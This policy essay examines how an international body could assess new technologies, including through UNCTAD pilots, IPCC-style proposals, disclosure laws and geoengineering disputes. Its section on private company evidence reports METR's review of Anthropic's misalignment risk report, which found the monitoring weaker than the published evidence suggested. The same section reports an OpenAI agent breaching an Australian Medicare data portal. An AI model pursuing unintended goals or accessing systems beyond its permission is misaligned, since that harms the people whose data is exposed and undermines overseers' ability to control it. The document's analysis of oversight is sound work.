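Most poorer countries have no assessment office and few scientists to staff one. In 2018 low-income countries published 8 scientific articles per million people, compared with 1,177 in high-income countries. From 2021 to 2024, UNCTAD tested whether such countries could carry out assessments with outside help. Zambia studied biogas, Seychelles studied agrivoltaics (producing crops and solar power on the same site), and South Africa studied electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water.

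UNCTAD's *Leveraging new technologies' impact through technology assessments* (2022) describes how countries can assess technologies. Each country appoints a steering committee, which includes officials from the sponsoring ministry, and a separate group of experts. They choose a technology, agree on the questions and goals, gather evidence from research and from the people affected, have outsiders check the work, and publish policy options.

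All three countries adopted their assessments and wrote action plans, according to UNCTAD (2024). But Plekhanov and Lim report that the steering committees only partly succeeded in connecting the work with senior policymakers. They also describe problems common to developing countries. Many cannot afford access to research journals, and the companies that know most about a technology may decline to take part because it earns them nothing. Governments rarely check afterwards whether an assessment changed a decision. The pilot was a fairly easy test, since each government had picked a technology it was interested in using and nobody had a strong reason to stop the study.

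### Proposals for an international body

In the 1980s a small UN office, the Centre for Science and Technology for Development, did part of this work. Its Advance Technology Alert System published bulletins on emerging technologies for developing countries. The UN closed the centre in a reorganisation in the early 1990s and moved its work to UNCTAD.

ETC Group, a campaign organisation that monitors new technologies, has called since the 2000s for a much stronger replacement, a binding treaty called the International Convention on the Evaluation of New Technologies. Under the treaty, the UN would track important technologies from an early stage and assess their social and physical effects, involving the people likely to be affected. An advantage of the proposal is that assessment would start before companies had invested heavily. But governments would have to accept outside judgements on their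 most promising industries, and they have never opened negotiations on it.

Campaigners had a better opportunity after the 2012 Rio conference on sustainable development, when governments agreed that countries needed more capacity for technology assessment and were discussing a UN Technology Facilitation Mechanism. Developing countries mainly wanted easier access to technology, richer ones wanted to protect patents, and ETC Group and its allies wanted the mechanism to assess technologies as well as spread them. The mechanism governments agreed on in 2015 has a team drawn from UN agencies, a yearly forum and an online platform. The forum is supposed to examine "technology needs and gaps", which means identifying what countries lack and doesn't include assessing what might harm them.

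The General Assembly has since encouraged governments and others to explore ways of conducting international assessments, according to the United Nations' *Technology foresight and technology assessment for sustainable development* (2025). It did not assign anyone to conduct one. The report suggests common standards for methods, so that countries can compare results, and global platforms that could help beginners.

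Miltos Ladikas of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has made the fullest case for going beyond this. In a chapter of the book by Hennen and colleagues, he and Andreas Stamm argue that countries can cooperate on a technology only if enough of them consider the same research acceptable. Some governments, for instance, see gene editing as a way to secure food supplies, while others see it as an unacceptable risk. Several UN agencies already assess technologies in their own fields, but nobody coordinates them, so they can duplicate one another's work or give the same government conflicting advice.

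Ladikas and Stamm think the ideal is a global body modelled on the IPCC. They recognise that the IPCC can draw on a large literature, while little may have been written about a new technology, so the body might have to pay for some original research. They say less about the drawbacks of copying the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Both men also advised UNCTAD on the Seychelles pilot, so they are well-informed advocates and not neutral.

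A network would be easier to start. Ladikas's *The need for an International Technology Assessment* describes how Austrian, German and Dutch institutes agreed to develop common principles and assess important technologies together. The resulting globalTA network has about 30 members around the world, but it lacks the legal status to apply for grants and has no money for joint projects. Plekhanov and Lim conclude that a truly global mechanism does not yet exist.

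The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs and the engineering standards body IEEE worked out a more detailed design for AI in 2023. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen list its five parts in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. A neutral technical organisation would continually assess which laws, practices and standards were gaining acceptance worldwide. A separate body with "limited enforcement powers" would promote compliance with global standards. The other parts are tools for certifying organisations, software for auditing AI systems, and a Global AI Observatory. The observatory would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most influential systems, collect facts about investment and use, study effects on areas such as jobs and health, draft model laws, and publish a yearly report.

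Wallach and colleagues think only the enforcement body would need a treaty, so governments could start on everything else immediately. Separating that body from the technical organisation is also sensible, because governments have more reason to dispute a finding if they expect it to bring a penalty. But Wallach and colleagues do not specify what the enforcement body's limited powers would be, and formal separation would not remove the incentive to dispute findings if the technical organisation's findings automatically triggered penalties.

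### Five tasks and the powers they need

These proposals are easier to judge when the work is divided into tasks, because some tasks need almost no power and others need a good deal.

| Task | What the body needs | Limited enforcement that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for new technologies | Freedom to choose subjects, and people who will report what they see | States pledge to report, and the body publishes who does |
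| Reviewing published evidence | Experts, access to journals and steady money | Membership dues, with loss of a vote for not paying |
| Inspecting unpublished evidence | Access to records, staff and products | Market access for companies that submit data |
| Recommending limits | A mandate to recommend, and a reputation for fairness | A voluntary code, with public criticism of those who ignore it |
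| Triggering action | A rule, agreed beforehand, that ties a finding to a response | A deadline for governments to vote or give reasons; conditions on trade |

**Scanning.** A body can learn a lot from patents, research papers and permit applications without anyone's permission, but most of its warnings will be false. Suppose the body looks at 1,000 technologies, of which 10 will eventually do serious harm. If it correctly flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it will flag about 58, and only 14 percent of those will be dangerous. A flag should therefore lead only to a quick review.

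The body cannot wait until it is surer of a technology's effects. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that society can change a technology most easily when it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Scanning for new technologies is useful mainly if it makes early study routine, so that work can start without governments first becoming alarmed.

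The body could **review published evidence**, as scientific panels do now. Experts often volunteer, but the body would still have to pay its staff. The UN AI Panel relies partly on donations, which a donor can stop, so dues would be safer. Under the UN Charter, a state that falls two years behind on its contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. This task needs a narrow penalty of that kind, but the Charter's penalty is slow, and a large contributor can owe a great deal before it applies.

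**Inspecting unpublished evidence.** A body can obtain companies' unpublished studies without a right to demand them, as an international group that evaluates pesticides has done since the 1960s. The group's experts, convened by the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, judge how much residue is safe in food, largely from these studies. Manufacturers hand them over because the group's conclusions feed into the Codex food standards, and farmers may have trouble exporting crops treated with a pesticide that has no Codex limit.

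Access to private evidence can change an assessment's conclusion. In 2015 the WHO's cancer research agency, which uses only publicly available evidence, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. A year later the pesticide group, which also had the companies' studies, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. The two were answering different questions, since the cancer agency judged whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all, while the pesticide group judged whether it would at the amounts people eat. Critics asked why they should trust studies that the manufacturers had paid for and outsiders could not read. Access would therefore be more useful to a global assessment body if it could publish enough detail for others to check its reasoning.

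**Recommending limits.** The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a charity with no legal authority, recommends limits on the radiation people receive from activities such as nuclear power. Its limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year. Many countries have written its limits into law, partly because few have the expertise to set their own and partly because a regulator can defend an international limit more easily than its own.

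A limit is never purely scientific, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and for whose benefit. Two governments can agree that an activity will kill one person in a million and still disagree about whether to allow it. The body would therefore have good reason to follow OTA and offer several options, with the likely consequences of each. But governments could easily ignore a body that only listed options, so it could publish the options first and then recommend one, with its reasons.

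A body without power to compel can still make it harder for governments to do nothing, if its recommendations require them to make a decision. The WHO's drug experts recommend how strictly the world should control a substance, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of governments, has to decide. In January 2019 the experts proposed taking cannabis out of the strictest category of the main drug treaty. Governments put off the vote until December 2020, then accepted the proposal by 27 to 25. The experts could not decide the result, but their proposal stayed on the agenda until governments voted on it.

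A global assessment body should not need unanimity to move from a finding to a response, because a few governments could then block even a requirement to inform buyers, as they have under the Rotterdam Convention. The convention requires exporters of listed hazardous chemicals to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept them, but it does not ban any chemicals. Its experts have recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, since the mid-2000s. Listing requires consensus, and a few governments, including those of the exporters Russia and Kazakhstan, have repeatedly blocked it.

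### Evidence that companies keep private

Outsiders usually see AI companies' private evidence only by invitation. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

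METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel that read only published documents would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. It is encouraging that a company let outsiders see unflattering evidence and publish a critical conclusion. But Anthropic could have refused, and a company with more to hide would have more reason to. Readers also have to take METR's word for what the examples contain.

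A company may also be slow to tell the people affected. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An international body could not have investigated the breach during those months, because even the Australian government did not know about it.

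Governments and the EU can require AI developers to provide information and access that an international body could only request. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and lets the European Commission demand documents and test the models itself. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report serious risks.

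Neither law would necessarily have helped Australia. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a minor data breach might not count. The reports also go to the authorities in California or the EU rather than to the country where the damage occurred. Aviation has a better rule. When an aircraft crashes abroad, the country where it crashed notifies the countries that registered and built it, and they can take part in the investigation. With AI, the company usually learns of an incident first, so the duty to notify would have to start with the company.

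Disclosure laws could therefore support an international body if they had two further clauses. The first would require a company to notify the government of any country its system had harmed, by the same deadline that applies at home. The second would let the national regulator share the evidence with the international body in confidence, and let the body publish its conclusions without the company's permission. Because the leading companies sell the same models in many countries, a good law in one large market could produce evidence useful to all those countries.

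The penalty for hiding an incident has to be large enough to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a company would lose $10 million in business if it reported an incident, and regulators discover one hidden incident in five. A company that cares only about money will hide it unless the fine is more than $50 million, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. If a confidential channel for employees raises the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine of just over $20 million is enough. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so compliance with its law probably depends more on employees, reputation and other legal risks than on the fine. Wallach and colleagues also recommend whistleblowing channels for AI. An international body could run one without a treaty, but only national law can stop an employer from punishing the person who uses it.

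This route has gaps. A law that applies to products on sale may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, though California also asks for summaries of the risks from internal use. Governments can withhold evidence for national security reasons or to protect a company they regard as a national champion. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, could each refuse to let their regulators share anything. The body should then publish which questions it could not answer and who held the evidence, which is at least a form of public criticism.

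### When governments refuse to commission a study

Governments can also stop an assessment before anyone asks for private evidence. Solar geoengineering is a proposed way to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. Some estimates put the cost of a modest programme at a few billion dollars a year, which a single large country could afford. Other countries might then suffer changes in rainfall without having had a say in the decision. This reverses the usual free-riding problem, in which all states do too little, because the danger is that one state will do too much.

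At the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, Switzerland and several other countries proposed that the UN Environment Programme assess geoengineering, including ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the options for governing it. The United States and Saudi Arabia were reportedly the main opponents. The United States argued that the IPCC was the right place for such work. Governments also disagreed about how strongly the proposal should call for precaution, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

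Switzerland tried again in 2024, proposing an expert group on solar geoengineering alone. This time much of the resistance came from countries that feared the technology. African governments, supported by Colombia, Fiji, Vanuatu and others, worried that an official study would make solar geoengineering look like a legitimate option, and wanted the assembly to oppose its use. Supporters of further research would not accept that, and Switzerland again withdrew its proposal.

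The fear that studying a technology will legitimise it has some basis. A study creates experts and budgets, and a government that wants to go ahead can quote the favourable parts. It could also make cutting emissions seem less urgent. But scientists and private companies are already working on the idea, and a country that has never studied the risks is badly placed to object to someone else's plan. This second argument seems stronger the less refusal does to stop the research. Opponents could accept it more easily if the terms of a study allowed the researchers to recommend against any use.

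Some assessment also went ahead despite the refusals. In 2023 the head of the UN Environment Programme published a review by a small group of independent experts, although the assembly had not requested one. In November 2019, months after the first failure, members of the Montreal Protocol asked their scientists to examine how solar geoengineering might affect the ozone layer, and the scientists included a chapter on it in their 2022 assessment. Governments accepted this narrow study, which fell within the work of an existing treaty, even though they could not agree on a broad one.

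A global body's founding rules could let its experts start reviews themselves, so that no government would have to vote for a study of something it disliked. Governments could still cut the budget later, as the US Congress did to its Office of Technology Assessment, or refuse to renew the mandate, so the experts would have to use this freedom with some care.

### A hypothetical technology

Suppose a company in country A has engineered a mild virus that spreads among wild rats and vaccinates them against a disease they pass to people. The disease kills 5,000 people a year in A and its neighbours, B and C. The vaccine could prevent most of these deaths, but nobody can recall the virus once it is released, and it might mutate into something dangerous. Spanish researchers tested a real self-spreading vaccine on rabbits on a small island around 2000.

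The company says nothing publicly, but the body notices a patent application, and an employee sends a warning through the body's confidential channel. Any 5 of the body's 40 experts can then open a quick review without A's consent, so no single government can prevent one. Requiring five experts also keeps one worried expert from starting dozens of reviews.

A dozen specialists then review the published research. A, a major donor, threatens to stop paying. The body could keep operating if it had a reserve and dues from many members, but not if it depended on donations. Ten of the specialists think a harmful mutation is very unlikely, and two disagree. The report presents the two dissenters' view in its own section and records how confident the others are. The rules also forbid governments from dismissing an expert for dissenting. Without these measures, the specialists would probably agree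 on wording so mild that readers could not tell there had been a disagreement.

The best evidence on mutation is in the company's unpublished laboratory records, which it declines to share. The regulator in A can insist on seeing them before it permits a trial, and A's law allows it to pass them on. If A refuses, B and C can make disclosure a condition for selling the company's other products in their markets, though this will have little effect if they are small customers. If that fails too, the body has to publish its report and state clearly what is missing.

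The recommendation could depend on the missing records. Suppose the experts are considering a two-year trial on an island before any release on the mainland. If the vaccine works perfectly, the delay would allow up to 10,000 deaths that it could have prevented. Suppose also that a dangerous mutation would kill 2 million people and that the trial would certainly reveal it. The trial would then prevent more deaths on average than the delay allows if the chance of such a mutation is above 0.5 percent, because 0.5 percent of 2 million is 10,000.

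| Chance of a dangerous mutation | Expected deaths from immediate release | Deaths from waiting two years | Choice with fewer expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 10,000 | Release now |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal |
| 1% | 20,000 | 10,000 | Trial first |

Even with good data, some people would reject this way of deciding, because an irreversible disaster may seem worse to them than a familiar disease that kills as many people. The people most affected should have a say before the experts choose. The body could hold citizens' juries in all three countries, draw the jurors by lot, pay them for their time, and let them question the company, its critics and the dissenting experts.

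The body could build on some earlier citizen consultations. In Mali, farmers on a citizens' jury heard competing evidence on genetically modified crops and recommended delaying the law needed to introduce them. Hennen and colleagues report that the National Assembly acted on the recommendation. They also describe World Wide Views, a project in which citizens in many countries discuss the same questions on the same day after reading the same balanced material. Its largest consultation, on climate and energy, involved 10,000 people in 76 countries. Such events do not give people control over the outcome, and a government that restricts free speech could pressure the participants. The body should publish the juries' conclusions unedited, answer them in its final report, and say if a government prevented a jury from meeting freely.

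The body recommends the island trial and asks its member governments to respond. They must vote within six months, and a two-thirds majority is enough, so A can't block the recommendation by itself, as it could if the vote had to be unanimous. Any government that rejects the recommendation must publish its reasons. Parliaments in all three countries can question their ministers before the vote.

Alternative routes like these matter because failure at any of the five stages can end the process. If each stage has an 80 percent chance of success, the process succeeds 33 percent of the time. If every stage has a second, independent route that is equally likely to work, this rises to 82 percent. The true improvement would be smaller because real obstacles are seldom independent. A government that withholds records, for example, will probably also vote against the recommendation.

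At the last stage, there may also be no other way to stop the release. If A loses the vote, it can ignore the result and go ahead. Its neighbours could threaten to restrict trade, donors could withdraw money from its health programmes, and A's own citizens could go to court if the law gives them grounds. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safety of genetically modified organisms, requires members to notify other countries when a release may spread harmfully across a border, but notification would not stop the virus. All these pressures work best before the release, because a later penalty cannot bring the virus back.
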